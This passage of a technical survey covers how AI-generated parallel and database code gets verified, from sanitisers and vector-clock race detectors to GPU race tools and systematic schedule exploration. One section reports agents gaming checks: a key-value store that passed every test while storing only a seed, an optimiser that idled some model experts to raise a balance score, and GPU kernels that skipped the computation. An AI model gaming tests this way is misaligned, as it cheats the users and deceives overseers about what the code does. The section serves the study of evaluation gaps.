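For its C++ programs, ParEVO relies on a benchmark suite with a separate output checker for each problem, according to Yang and colleagues' instructions for running it. Like the BFS checker in the previous section, these checkers can pass a program that lacks a bounds check or makes a forbidden write, as long as its output is correct.

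### The race check on ParEVO's training programs

ParEVO's developers also trained models to write code with ParlayLib, a C++ library of ready-made parallel operations. The training corpus contains 13,820 tasks with solutions. They ran all of it under ThreadSanitizer, which checks for data races as programs run. It flagged about 150 possible races or runtime errors. The developers inspected 50 of these by hand and found no genuine data race.

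How much this rules out depends on how the 50 cases were chosen. If they were chosen at random, the 150 are unlikely to include eight or more genuine races, because a sample of 50 would miss all of them less than 4% of the time. If there were seven, it would miss them all about 5% of the time. This calculation doesn't apply if the cases were chosen because they were the easiest to judge. The inspection also doesn't cover races that ThreadSanitizer failed to flag.

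The developers also read through 100 programs from the corpus and report that the tests executed every line, and that therefore no parallel logic escaped verification. But a test can execute every line of the lost-increment program from the first section and still get the right count, because the error depends on the order in which two threads run their instructions, which line coverage doesn't measure.

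The result fits the claim by Yang and colleagues that code built from such library operations has structurally fewer data races, because the programmer writes less of the synchronisation. But the check covered the training programs, not the Rust programs in the table, which came out of the search and use raw pointers freely.

The trained models offer some evidence on whether faster code is riskier. On graph problems, training one model on ParlayLib code raised the share of its programs that passed the tests from 42% to 76%, while the average speed-up fell from about 21 times to 13 times. Yang and colleagues attribute both changes to a preference for safe library operations over risky atomics. In one pair of shortest-path programs, the version with atomics was 27 times as fast as the one without. This shows that optimising for speed can favour the riskier style, but not that fast programs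 are faulty, since the atomic version may be perfectly correct.

### Wrong answers without any threads

Sequential code has only one interleaving, so tests of it are easier to interpret. Barati Nia, Dindoost and Bader (2025), in *Evaluating Efficiency and Novelty of LLM-Generated Code for Graph Analysis*, asked eight language models for fast sequential C programs. The first experiment used triangle counting, which means counting the sets of three vertices that are joined to each other. Each model received the source code of a collection of triangle-counting programs and had to write the fastest program it could for the same task. The graphs were in the CSR format used for BFS earlier.

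All eight programs fitted into the existing code without modification, but three miscounted the triangles. Two of the five correct programs were faster than the human-written ones. In the second experiment, the models had no existing solution to work from. Barati Nia and colleagues counted a program as ready to use if it compiled, passed every test and ran in acceptable time. The weakest models wrote ready-to-use programs for one of the six graph problems (17%), and the best did so for five (83%).

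The models date from the first half of 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. The three miscounts are still a useful example of tests catching errors in code that looked finished. They also show how much such tests depend on having a trusted program to compare with, because a triangle count is a single number and nobody can tell from the number alone whether it is right.

Other faults get through because no test includes the input that triggers them. In *Bespoke OLAP*, Wehrstein, Eckmann and colleagues (2026) built a system that generates a complete database engine for one fixed set of analytical queries and checks it by automated validation. On two standard benchmarks, single-threaded versions of the generated engines were 11 and 45 times faster in total running time than DuckDB, a general-purpose engine. *GenDB-V* (2026), which presents a rival system that adds formal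 verification, reports an inspection of code generated by Bespoke OLAP. The inspectors found assumptions in the code, then built databases that broke them while obeying the declared data types and keys.

They found several silent errors. One query miscounted any group with more than 2^24 rows, or about 16.8 million. The cause may be that the count was stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, which stops rising at that size because the format cannot represent 2^24 + 1. Two other queries used a large negative constant to mean "no result", although real values can fall below it. For one of these, the inspectors needed only the original data, from US company filings, rather than a specially built database. Choosing a currency that the generator had not seen produced a total below the constant.

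None of these errors depends on timing, so repeating the original queries would not reveal them. The inspectors knew which other inputs to try because they had read the code.

### A database that stored nothing

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an accepted program that, unlike those in the cases so far, did not attempt the task. A coding agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. Its version handled about six times as many operations per second and passed every correctness test. But the values in the benchmark followed a predictable pattern, so the program stored only the pattern's starting number, or seed, and recalculated each value when the benchmark read it.

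The program had never saved the users' values, which goes beyond a loss of durability, the guarantee that saved data will survive a crash. If the data had been arbitrary, the program would have had nothing to return. Testers could have caught this by writing fresh random values and reading them back, because no short seed can reproduce such values.

Krentsel and colleagues trace the failure to two gaps. The first, which they call a requirement gap, was that the written requirements did not say that the store must keep whatever values its users supply. They admit that it had not occurred to them to say so. The second was that the test data was predictable, unlike real data. They call this a model gap, meaning a gap in the model of the conditions in which the program will run. Closing one gap would not have closed the other. They distinguish both from an evaluation gap, in which the requirements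 and conditions are right but the tests fail to cover them all.

They apply the same distinction to locks. If the tests happen to miss a rare race, that is an ordinary evaluation failure. If an agent removes locks to gain speed, and the assumed conditions leave out the workload that would expose the race, they call it reward hacking, meaning the search selected the program because its bad behaviour improved the score. This requires no intent to deceive. The lock example is hypothetical, but it matches the selection effect in the previous section.

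Krentsel and colleagues list a real case in which the only fault was in the scoring rule. An optimiser had to balance work among the "experts" of an AI model, which are separate parts that each process some of the input. It improved the balance score by sending some experts no work. More realistic test data would not have helped, because the rule did not require every expert to receive work. Some generated GPU kernels have also passed output checks without doing the required computation.

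### How cases come to be reported

A single case is enough to refute the claim that any program that passes a given check is correct. The key-value store does this for its benchmark, and the miscounted rows do it for Bespoke OLAP's validation. But a collection of such cases doesn't give a failure rate, because it leaves out the correct programs that passed and the faulty ones nobody reported. Ten reported failures could come from 20 faulty programs or from 1,000.

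People who report cases also choose them for a purpose. ParEVO's developers printed pairs of programs to illustrate their improvements, and the missing bounds checks appear there as a source of speed. The inspectors of Bespoke OLAP were presenting a competing system and looked for inputs that would break the code. The errors they found are real, but ordinary users might encounter them much less often than the inspectors did. Krentsel and colleagues chose the key-value store to illustrate a theory.

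*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells the key-value story from a conference talk by Ion Stoica, who co-wrote the Krentsel paper. The talk, the paper and the newsletter therefore all describe the same event.

None of the cases in this section is a confirmed data race in a program that an AI optimiser accepted. That is weak evidence that such races are rare, because they are hard to observe. Anyone who reads the key-value program can see that it stores nothing, but a race that spoils one run in 100,000 may look like a hardware glitch and never be traced to its cause.

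Estimating how often wrong programs are accepted requires applying a stricter check to every program in a defined accepted set. Krentsel and colleagues cite such an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI systems fix reported problems in real software. Of the fixes the benchmark had accepted, 7.8% failed the software developers' own tests. *SpecBench* (2026) builds the stricter check into the benchmark. The coding agent can see tests that exercise each feature separately, while hidden tests combine the features as a real user might. For a database, the visible tests might cover selecting, joining and grouping data separately, and a hidden test might need all three in one query. The difference between the agent's scores on the two sets measures how much better its program fits the visible tests than the task, and includes honest mistakes as well as shortcuts. For parallel programs,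 hidden tests that vary only the input would still leave the interleaving to chance.

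## Sanitisers and dynamic race detectors

A sanitiser can catch faults that leave a program's output intact, because it checks memory accesses directly. The compiler inserts a short check at each load and store, and a runtime library keeps the records the checks use. The developer runs the program on ordinary test inputs, and if a check fails, the sanitiser reports the line. A run with no reports is evidence only about the errors those records can reveal.

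### Memory errors

Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, in *AddressSanitizer*, present a tool that finds accesses outside heap, stack and global objects, and uses of heap memory that the program has already freed. It sets aside a region called shadow memory, in which one byte describes eight bytes of the program's memory. Microsoft's documentation gives the mapping as

shadow address = (address >> 3) + offset

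The shift `>> 3` divides the address by eight, and the offset stays fixed during the run. A shadow byte of 0 means the program may use all eight bytes, a value k from 1 to 7 means it may use only the first k, and a negative value means it may use none. For an eight-byte access, the inserted code reports an error unless the shadow byte is 0. For a smaller access to a partly usable group, it adds the access's size to its starting position in the group and reports an error if the sum exceeds k.

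In the BFS example, `edges` has five four-byte entries, so its shadow bytes are 0, 0 and 4. Reading `edges[4]` touches the first four bytes of the third group, which the tool allows because 0 + 4 does not exceed 4. Reading `edges[5]` touches the last four bytes of that group, and the tool reports the read because 4 + 4 exceeds 4.

If the array had six entries, it would fill its three groups exactly, and the next address might belong to another array. AddressSanitizer therefore replaces the memory allocator with one that leaves an unusable gap, or redzone, around each block. The compiler adds similar gaps around stack and global arrays. When the program frees a block, the allocator marks it as unusable and keeps it in quarantine before reusing it, so that a later access through the old pointer hits marked memory. Because the quarantine has a limited size, the allocator may eventually reuse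 the block, and an access through the old pointer then passes the check.

An access can also jump over a redzone. If a malformed graph refers to vertex 1,000, `dist[1000]` lies 4,000 bytes past the start of a 20-byte array. If another live array occupies that address, its shadow byte is 0 and BFS can overwrite that array without triggering a report.

There may be no redzone between two arrays. Suppose a program allocates one large block of memory and places `edges` and `dist` in it, one after the other. Code that looks up vertex 4's nonexistent first neighbour at `edges[5]`, as in the first section, then reads `dist[0]`. If it discards the value, the distances are right and AddressSanitizer reports nothing. *KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues, 2026) reports a fault of this kind in a GPU kernel that loads eight numbers at a time. Given a one-element array, the kernel reads seven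 elements too many. If the array is part of a larger allocation, tools that check only the bounds of allocations cannot detect the fault.

Two related tools detect other errors. *MemorySanitizer*, by Stepanov and Serebryany, describes a tool of the same name that tracks which bits of memory the program has initialised. It copies this information along with the data, so it can report an uninitialised value when the program uses it rather than when the program copies it. If line 1 of BFS skipped a vertex, the comparison on line 8 would trigger a report. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer checks other language rules, such as those on signed overflow and misaligned pointers. If `INF` is the largest possible integer, `dist[v] + 1` overflows for any vertex that BFS has not reached, and the tool reports it. None of these three tools checks whether accesses by different threads are ordered.

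### Putting two threads' accesses in order

A race detector has to decide whether one access happened before another. Many do this with vector clocks. Each thread has a number that rises at certain points in its execution, and a clock that lists the latest number it has learned for every thread, including itself. The detector follows three rules:

1. When a thread unlocks a mutex or makes a release store, the detector copies the thread's clock to the mutex or flag, then adds 1 to the thread's own number.
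2. When another thread locks that mutex, or makes an acquire load that reads the stored value, the detector raises each entry in that thread's clock to match the copy wherever the copy is larger.
3. An earlier access by thread A at number c happened before thread B's current operation if B's entry for A is at least c.

In the flag example from the first section, thread A passes a value to thread B through `x`. The version here adds a mistake: A stores its next message in `x` without checking that B has finished reading. Each clock below lists A's number first and B's second.

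| Step | Operation | A's clock | B's clock | Flag's clock | Check on `x` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | [1, 0] | [0, 1] | [0, 0] | |
| 1 | A writes 123 to `x` | [1, 0] | [0, 1] | [0, 0] | No earlier access |
| 2 | A sets the flag (release) | [2, 0] | [0, 1] | [1, 0] | |
| 3 | B reads the flag (acquire) | [2, 0] | [1, 1] | [1, 0] | |
| 4 | B reads `x` | [2, 0] | [1, 1] | [1, 0] | A wrote at 1, and B's entry for A is 1: ordered |
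| 5 | A writes 456 to `x` | [2, 0] | [1, 1] | [1, 0] | B read at 1, but A's entry for B is 0: race |

The detector reports step 5 even if it came a full second after step 4 and B read the right value. Because the two accesses don't have to happen at the same time, the detector is far more sensitive than a test that checks only for wrong answers.

The detector needs more time and memory as the number of threads grows. With 32 threads, each clock has 32 entries, and a simple detector would keep one clock for the reads and one for the writes of every memory location. FastTrack, an algorithm from 2009, avoids most of this work. Until the first race on a location, each write to it happens after the previous one, so an access that happens after the latest write also happens after all earlier writes. In place of the clock for writes, FastTrack therefore stores only the thread that made the latest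 write and that thread's clock value at the time. This pair is called an epoch, and FastTrack checks it with a single comparison.

Reads are harder to record compactly than writes because two reads can be concurrent without racing. The threads for vertices 2 and 3 may both read `dist[4]`, and a later write must be ordered after both reads to avoid a race. FastTrack keeps a single epoch for reads while they are ordered, and switches to a full vector clock when two reads are concurrent.

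ThreadSanitizer, the race detector in the LLVM compiler project, simplifies the records further. According to *TSanv3 Shadow*, a set of notes on its internals, it keeps at most four records for each eight-byte word of memory. Each record holds the thread, its number, the bytes it accessed, and whether the access was a read or a write and whether it was atomic. In LLVM's source file *tsan_rtl_access.cpp*, the tool compares each new access with these records. It reports a race unless the two accesses touch different bytes, come from the same thread, are both reads or are both atomic, or unless the current thread's clock shows that the earlier access happened before the new one.

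### What the checks cost

| Tool | Running time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| AddressSanitizer | 2× | 3× |
| MemorySanitizer | 2.5× | 2× |
| ThreadSanitizer | 5–15× | 5–10× |

The running time for AddressSanitizer comes from LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* page, and its memory use comes from the documentation of IREE, a compiler for machine-learning models. The MemorySanitizer figures come from Stepanov and Serebryany, though IREE's documentation lists a slowdown of 3×.

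LLVM's *ThreadSanitizer* page gives the figures in the last row, but its memory figure may be out of date. LLVM's *tsan* release note for the current runtime says the new runtime halved shadow memory to twice the program's own memory, which matches four four-byte records for every eight bytes of program memory. HPC Wiki's *ThreadSanitizer* page puts total memory use at 2–5×.

Part of the slowdown comes from reading the records, which all the threads share. In an experiment in *TSanv3 Shadow*, a Fourier transform on 32 threads took 8.4 seconds with the normal version of the tool and 6.9 seconds with a version that did not load the records. Such slowdowns are usually acceptable in testing but not in everyday use, so the tool checks only a small share of a program's runs.

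### How a race escapes

The detector can compare only accesses that occurred during the run, so what it finds depends on the input, as with the two-vertex graph in the first section. Chatterjee and colleagues give another example, from an AI-optimised kernel that copies entries out of a cache and then clears them. If the input lists the same cache position twice, two groups of threads use the same entry, and one may read zeros that the other has just written. No dynamic detector can find this race if the test input has no repeated positions.

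Fuzzing, which generates large numbers of inputs automatically, can help. *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* presents a tool that combines fuzzing with sanitisers for programs in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs. The tool found 43 previously unknown bugs in 14 programs, including data races. But Chatterjee and colleagues note that cuFuzz's coverage measure does not distinguish between interleavings, so it can guide the search towards new code but not towards new thread timings.

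ThreadSanitizer can also miss a race because it has overwritten the record of an earlier access. It has four slots for each word, and when all four are full, it overwrites one roughly at random. Suppose thread A reads `dist[4]` and thread Z later writes to it, with nothing ordering the two accesses. In between, thirteen other threads read `dist[4]`, and each synchronises with Z before Z writes. The first three reads fill the remaining slots, and each of the other ten overwrites one of the four. A's record survives with probability (3/4)^10, or about 6%. In the other 94% of cases, the tool compares Z's write only with reads that were ordered before it, and misses the race. Graph code is prone to this because popular vertices are read often and, with four-byte distances, two vertices share each set of four slots.

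Uninstrumented libraries, which are compiled without the detector's checks, cause both missed races and false reports. The detector does not record most of the library's memory accesses, so it misses races that involve them. It may also miss the library's synchronisation and report a race between accesses that are in fact ordered.

This matters for OpenMP, a standard that lets programmers parallelise a loop in C, C++ or Fortran with a one-line annotation. Its runtime library, which supplies the threads and barriers, is usually not instrumented. The tool Archer passes the runtime's synchronisation events to ThreadSanitizer, which removes many of the false alarms. The OpenMP experiment in *TSanv3 Shadow* also uses a setting that ignores accesses from uninstrumented modules. This makes the reports cleaner but misses any real races in those modules.

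### Orderings that arose by chance

A race can escape even if the run executes both accesses and the detector records everything. Suppose two threads write to `x` without holding a lock, but each also uses lock `m` to update a counter of its own:

| Thread A | Thread B |
|---|---|
| `x = 1` | lock `m` |
| lock `m` | `b = b + 1` |
| `a = a + 1` | unlock `m` |
| unlock `m` | `x = 2` |

If thread A takes the lock first, its write to `x` happens before its unlock, which happens before thread B's lock and therefore before B's write. A vector-clock detector treats the writes as ordered and reports nothing. If B takes the lock first, nothing orders the writes, and the detector reports a race. If the program always starts A first, A may take the lock first in all of a thousand runs, and the detector would miss the race every time.

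The lockset method does not depend on which thread runs first. In its simplest form, the detector records which locks a thread holds each time it accesses a variable, and keeps only those held at every access so far. If several threads use the variable and no common lock remains, the detector reports a possible race. Here, neither thread holds a lock when it writes `x`, so the detector reports the race in either order.

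The lockset method can report false races because programs can also order accesses without locks. It would report steps 1 to 4 of the flag example, which are correct, because no thread holds a lock. In BFS, it could report nearly every distance that one thread writes in one pass and another reads in the next, even though a barrier separates the passes. In GPU code, a tool also has to infer locks from patterns in the code because, as *SuperCollider* (Stephenson, Damani and colleagues, 2026) points out, CUDA has no standard way to take a lock.

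Predictive detection checks whether the operations in a recorded run could have occurred in another order that exposes a race. A reordering must keep each thread's own steps in order, and two threads must never hold the same lock at once. Every read must also get its value from the same write as before, since a different value might change the thread's execution path. In the example, the two locked sections update different variables, so B's could have come first, and a predictor can report the race even though the recorded order did not expose it.

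If both threads updated the same counter, the predictor would have to stay silent. B's read of the counter got its value from A, so B's section cannot move ahead of A's under these rules. The race on `x` is still real, because B writes to `x` whatever the counter says, but establishing that requires an analysis of the code as well as the recording. The number of possible reorderings also grows very fast, and practical predictors consider only some of them. *Predictive Data Race Detection for GPUs* (2021) takes the approach to graphics processors. (Papers on prediction often call a tool "sound" if every race it reports is real, which is the reverse of the meaning given in the first section.)

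### A verdict for every schedule on one input

For some programs, a single run can show whether a given input can cause a race. In a fork-join program, tasks synchronise only by starting child tasks and waiting for them to finish. The program's structure therefore determines which operations are ordered, so a detector can find a race however the tasks were scheduled in that run. Cilksan, a detector for the Cilk extension of C and C++, relies on this.

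One way to track the order is to number the tasks twice, first in the order of a serial run that always takes the left branch of a fork first, then in the order of one that always takes the right branch first. Two tasks are ordered if the same one comes first in both numberings, but can run in parallel if they swap places. In the second pass of BFS, the tasks for vertices 2 and 3 swap places, so their plain accesses to `dist[4]` race. Tasks from different passes never swap, because each pass has to finish before the next begins.

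The guarantee holds because, if such a run has no race, each read has the same latest write before it in every schedule and so returns the same value. Every schedule therefore takes the same branches and makes the same accesses, and none of them has a race. So if any schedule has a race on that input, a complete detector will find one in its single run, although it may not list them all.

This argument fails for code that uses locks or atomic operations, because they let timing affect values. In the atomic version of BFS, timing can determine whether a thread finds that a neighbour's distance needs lowering. If the code makes a plain access only when it does, one run might never execute that access.

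The guarantee can apply to the BFS variant that reads from one array and writes to another, if each task writes only its own vertex's distance and returns to its parent whether that distance changed. One run with no reported races then covers every schedule on that graph, but it doesn't cover other graphs.

### Detectors for GPUs

A GPU groups its threads into warps of 32, which usually execute the same instruction together, and groups warps into blocks. Each block has its own small, fast shared memory, and all blocks use the larger global memory. Keeping a full history of memory accesses for tens of thousands of threads takes a lot of time and memory, so the main tools make different compromises.

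NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer analyses detailed traces of memory accesses, but its race checker covers only shared memory. iGUARD also covers global memory. It combines happens-before and lockset analysis, and records the last writer and last accessor of each word. Both tools add their checks to compiled machine code, so they can examine libraries without the source.

The drawback is that the compiler may already have optimised a race away, along with the program's intended behaviour. Stephenson and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which every thread in a block sets a shared total to 0, then atomically adds 4 to it. The plain writes race if there is more than one thread. A compiler may assume there are no races, so it could reduce the kernel to one that just stores 4. A detector would then find no race on the total, even though the new code gives the wrong answer.

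Stephenson and colleagues' tool, SuperCollider, detects races without keeping a history. After each plain read, it waits for a random time, reads the location again and reports a race if the value has changed. After each plain write, it checks in the same way that the written value has not changed. A correct program cannot fail these checks, because no other thread is allowed to change the location at that point without synchronisation. SuperCollider also reports any two threads in the same warp that write to the same address at once.

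SuperCollider detects races by checking whether a value changes during a wait. In BFS, if one thread writes 2 to `dist[4]` and another overwrites it with 3 during the wait, SuperCollider reports a race. If both write 2, it reports a race only if the threads are in the same warp and write at the same time. It also misses a race if the value changes and then changes back before the second read.

Blocks that never run at the same time pose another problem. A GPU often has too many blocks to run at once, so the first and last may never overlap. SuperCollider can renumber the N blocks by the formula

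new number = (a × old number + b) mod N

where a and N have no common factor, so that no two blocks get the same number. Stephenson and colleagues report that this exposed no additional races in the applications they tested, but it did make some programs hang because they relied on a particular block running early.

On 59 programs that all three tools could finish, SuperCollider slowed execution by a geometric mean factor of 5.9, iGUARD by 159 and Compute Sanitizer by 178. iGUARD also keeps up to four bytes of records for every byte of program memory. It ran out of memory on a 48 GB card when checking a graph program that already used 15.3 GiB.

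SuperCollider found more than 90 races in libraries and benchmark programs, and one in NVIDIA's CUDA Programming Guide. Its results depend partly on chance. Stephenson and colleagues ran it five times on one benchmark collection, with a maximum wait of 5 microseconds after each read. Across the five runs it found 48 races, 43 of them in every run and three in only one. With the shortest wait, it found 35.

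### Scores on planted errors

Stephenson and colleagues also built cuHadron, a suite of 27 small tests. Of these, 23 contain a planted race and four are race-free controls.

| Tests | iGUARD | Compute Sanitizer | SuperCollider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 races within one kernel launch | 1 | 9 | 13 |
| 9 races involving another kernel, a copy started by the CPU, another GPU or the CPU | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| All 23 races | 1 | 9 | 20 |
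| 4 race-free controls wrongly flagged | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The same team built SuperCollider and the test suite, and chose the tests partly to show what SuperCollider could do. Many of the tests use recent features, such as asynchronous copies, that older tools don't support. iGUARD's two false alarms came from threads that wrote different bytes of the same word, and both disappeared when Stephenson and colleagues set iGUARD to track single bytes. SuperCollider missed three races. One involved a kind of copy it doesn't support, and in the other two the GPU wrote data that the CPU or a copy operation was reading. SuperCollider missed those two because its checks run only on the GPU and can't re-read the value from the CPU or copy side.

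iGUARD's score depends heavily on the tests. It found 4% of the races in cuHadron. Nayak, Ghosh and Basu (2026), who were also presenting a rival tool in *Towards an Accurate GPU Data Race Detector*, ran iGUARD on 22 more ordinary programs. It found six of the 15 races (40%) and missed the others because they did not show up in the run. On a set of small graph programs, which a later section covers, it found 97% on all but the tiniest inputs. None of these figures gives the chance that iGUARD will catch a race in a new program.

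Memory checkers have a comparable suite from the developers of cuCatch, a research tool for CUDA. Chatterjee and colleagues, whose proof-based system found all 56 of its planted errors, give these scores for the dynamic tools:

| Type of error | Planted | Compute Sanitizer | cuCatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of memory outside its lifetime | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Out of bounds, heap | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| Out of bounds, stack | 16 | 4 | 12 |
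| Out of bounds, shared memory | 12 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 56 | 20 | 40 |

The misses follow the same pattern as the BFS examples. Compute Sanitizer missed overflows that landed some distance from the array. cuCatch caught some of these but missed accesses that left an array and stayed within the same allocation. It missed 16 errors even on its own developers' suite.

### "Never emitted"

*Small Language Models as Compiler Experts* (Devadiga, 2025) relies on sanitisers to make AI-written parallel code safe. The system uses language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to plan how to parallelise C and C++ programs, including breadth-first search. It checks the results with a static analyser, regression tests and sanitisers. Devadiga claims the sanitisers catch every incorrect transformation, so that "unsafe parallel code is never emitted in deployed settings".

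The evidence does not support the claim of "never". The paper does not name the sanitisers or give the inputs, thread counts or number of runs. It reports that a substantial share of the generated programs failed the checks, but this covers only the faults that the checks caught. Finding the ones they missed would require an audit like that of SWE-bench Verified, or a trial with planted faults like those in cuHadron. If 10% of the candidates were unsafe and the sanitisers caught 90% of them, the filter would be very useful, but about 1.1% of the accepted programs would still be unsafe.

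The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile with the claim that the sanitiser check rejects every unsafe program. With the best prompting method, 88% of programs passed verification but only 85% passed the sanitisers. If both figures describe the same programs, at least 3% of them counted as verified without passing the sanitisers.

Devadiga reproduces one generated program, a parallel matrix multiplication that reads arrays `A` and `B` and writes the product to `C`. Each thread writes its own elements of `C`, so there is no race if the three arrays are separate. But a caller can pass the same array as both `A` and `C`, and then some threads overwrite elements that others are reading. The original sequential version would also give a useless product on such a call, but only the parallel version would have undefined behaviour. A sanitiser run with three separate arrays can execute every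 line of the function and find nothing wrong.

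## Exploring thread schedules systematically

In an ordinary run, the operating system decides which thread runs next, and a race detector can examine only the resulting schedule. A controlled scheduler takes over that decision. It adds a scheduling point before each operation that can affect another thread, lets one thread run at a time, and picks which thread continues from each point. Because it records its choices, a developer can replay a failing run exactly. *Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs*, by Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues, describes CHESS, an early tool of this kind. *Fray* (2025) presents a controlled scheduler for Java and related languages.

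The scheduler only produces the runs, so an assertion, a crash, a race detector or an output check still has to reveal any errors.

### One run for each class of schedules

Stateless model checking runs a program repeatedly, under a different schedule each time, until it has covered every schedule that matters. *Value-centric Dynamic Partial Order Reduction* (2019) explains that the method is "stateless" because it explores whole runs and stores only a few of them, rather than storing every program state it reaches. Other model checkers, such as Java Pathfinder, store states and abandon a run when it reaches one they have already explored. All these tools execute the program itself, so nobody has to trust a separate model of it, such as one that an AI writes from a description.

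Partial-order reduction reduces the number of runs by trying one schedule from each class of equivalent interleavings. Two interleavings are equivalent if they have the same steps and order the conflicting ones the same way. Two steps conflict if different threads take them, they access the same location and at least one of them is a write.

In the store-buffering program from the first section, thread A runs `x = 1` (A1) and `r0 = y` (A2), while thread B runs `y = 1` (B1) and `r1 = x` (B2). A1 conflicts with B2, and A2 conflicts with B1. The six interleavings fall into three classes:

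| Interleavings in the class | `r0` / `r1` |
|---|---|
| A1 A2 B1 B2 | 0/1 |
| A1 B1 A2 B2, A1 B1 B2 A2, B1 A1 A2 B2, B1 A1 B2 A2 | 1/1 |
| B1 B2 A1 A2 | 1/0 |

Three runs are therefore enough to cover all six interleavings. A dynamic version of the method finds the classes as it runs the program. Suppose the first run is A1 A2 B1 B2. The tool detects that A2 read `y` before B1 wrote it, so it schedules a run with B1 before A2 and gets 1/1. It then reverses A1 and B2 and gets 1/0. The only other combination, with A2 before B1 and B2 before A1, is impossible because it contradicts the order of steps within the threads.

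The saving grows when threads share little. Two threads of ten steps each have 184,756 interleavings. If only one step in each thread conflicts with the other thread, these interleavings fall into two classes, and two runs cover them all.

Some methods run more than one schedule from the same equivalence class. *Quasi-Optimal Partial Order Reduction* (Nguyen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2018) presents a program whose number of classes grows in proportion to its size, but on which a leading method explores exponentially many redundant schedules. An "optimal" method runs at most one schedule from each class.

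Even an optimal method is slow when there are too many classes. If eight BFS threads each set `updated` to true once in the same pass, those writes can occur in 8! = 40,320 orders. With 20 threads, there are about 2.4 × 10^18. Every order leaves the flag true, but the standard definition of equivalence puts each in a different class because the writes conflict. Coarser definitions can merge some classes like these.

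The search also has to end. According to *Data-centric Dynamic Partial Order Reduction* (2016), the dynamic method covers every class if the program has finitely many states and never returns to an earlier one. A thread that loops until another thread sets a flag can break this condition, so tools limit such loops. A finished search covers every interleaving of the program on one input, up to that limit. This guarantee also holds for code with locks and atomic operations, unlike the single-run guarantee for fork-join programs in the previous section.

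### Limiting preemptions

If a full search would take too long, the tool can try the simplest schedules first. In *Iterative Context Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs* (2007), Musuvathi and Qadeer proposed ordering schedules by the number of preemptions. A preemption occurs when the scheduler interrupts a thread that could have continued, so a switch does not count if the running thread has finished or is waiting for a lock.

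Suppose a program has n threads, each takes at most k steps, and at most b of those steps can block. The number of runs with exactly c preemptions is at most

C(nk, c) × (nb + c)!

The first factor is the number of ways to choose which c of the nk steps to interrupt. The interruptions and blocking steps divide the run into at most nb + c stretches, and the second factor is the number of ways to order these stretches.

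For two threads of a hundred steps each, which block only when they finish, the limits are:

| Preemptions | Maximum number of runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 477,600 |
| Any number | about 10^59 |

With two preemptions, making the threads ten times as long multiplies the limit by about a hundred, while the total number of interleavings would grow by a factor with hundreds of digits.

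One preemption is enough to lose an increment. The scheduler interrupts one thread between its read and its write, and lets the other run to the end. One preemption is also enough to cause the stale write to `dist[4]` in BFS if each vertex has its own thread.

If a search covers all runs with up to c preemptions without finding an error, any remaining error on that input needs at least c + 1 preemptions. Musuvathi and Qadeer found nine previously unknown bugs in real programs, and each took at most two preemptions to trigger. But a low bound can leave much of a program's behaviour unexplored. In their test of a work-stealing queue, which lets idle threads take work from busy ones, the search needed a bound of eight preemptions to reach 90% of the possible states and eleven to reach them all.

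CHESS further reduces the number of runs by switching threads only at synchronisation operations. This is safe only if the program has no data races, so CHESS also checks in each run that synchronisation orders all other memory accesses.

A study of real bugs supports the use of small bounds. *Learning from Mistakes* (Lu, Park and colleagues, 2008) examined 105 concurrency bugs from the MySQL database, the Apache web server, the Mozilla browser suite and the OpenOffice suite. For 101 of them, triggering the bug involved at most two threads. For 92%, enforcing a certain order among at most four memory accesses or lock operations guaranteed the failure, however the rest of the program ran.

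Lu and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to scientific programs, which resemble parallel graph code more than web servers do. They also selected bug reports with clear explanations of the cause. If bugs that need many threads are harder to explain, the sample contains too few of them.

*A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) later found the same pattern in different software. Of the 200 kernel bugs it analysed, 98.5% needed no more than two threads. However, 27.5% appeared only when a particular hardware or software interrupt occurred, and a tool that controls only threads would miss those.

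### Random schedules with a guaranteed chance

Probabilistic concurrency testing (PCT) picks schedules at random, but in a way that guarantees a minimum chance of finding certain bugs. Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (2010), define the depth of a bug as the smallest number of ordering constraints that is sufficient to trigger it. If a program fails whenever one thread uses an object before another creates it, the depth is 1. A lost increment has depth 2, because each thread's read must come before the other's write. (Definitions vary: *Hitting Families of Schedules for Asynchronous Programs* (2016) counts the events involved, so the object bug would have depth 2.)

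To look for bugs of depth d, PCT does the following in each run:

1. It gives the threads random priorities.
2. It picks d − 1 steps of the run at random as change points.
3. It always runs the thread with the highest priority that isn't blocked. When a thread reaches a change point, its priority drops below all the initial ones.

For a program with at most n threads and k steps in total, each run finds a given bug of depth d with a probability of at least

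1 / (n × k^(d−1))

The lost increment illustrates the reasoning behind the formula. To lose the increment, PCT must interrupt one thread between its read and its write, and the single change point falls there with probability 1/k. The other thread must also not run too early. This is guaranteed if it starts with the lowest of the n priorities, which happens with probability 1/n.

With 8 threads and a million steps, the guarantee for depth 2 is 1 in 8 million per run:

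| Depth | Guaranteed chance per run | Runs for a 95% chance of finding the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 8 | 23 |
| 2 | 1 in 8 million | 24 million |
| 3 | 1 in 8 trillion | 24 trillion |

At one run per second, 24 million runs would take 277 days. Burckhardt and colleagues therefore place change points only at synchronisation operations and at accesses involved in data races, because interrupting a thread elsewhere cannot produce new behaviour. If only 1,000 of the million steps qualify, the guarantee improves to 1 in 8,000, and 24,000 runs take under seven hours.

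PCT guarantees a minimum chance of finding a bug in each run, and the real chance is often far higher. In tests of three bugs of depth 2, PCT found them in 70%, 16% and 0.2% of runs, compared with guarantees of 0.01%, 0.002% and 0.03%. Ordinary stress testing found none of the three in a million runs.

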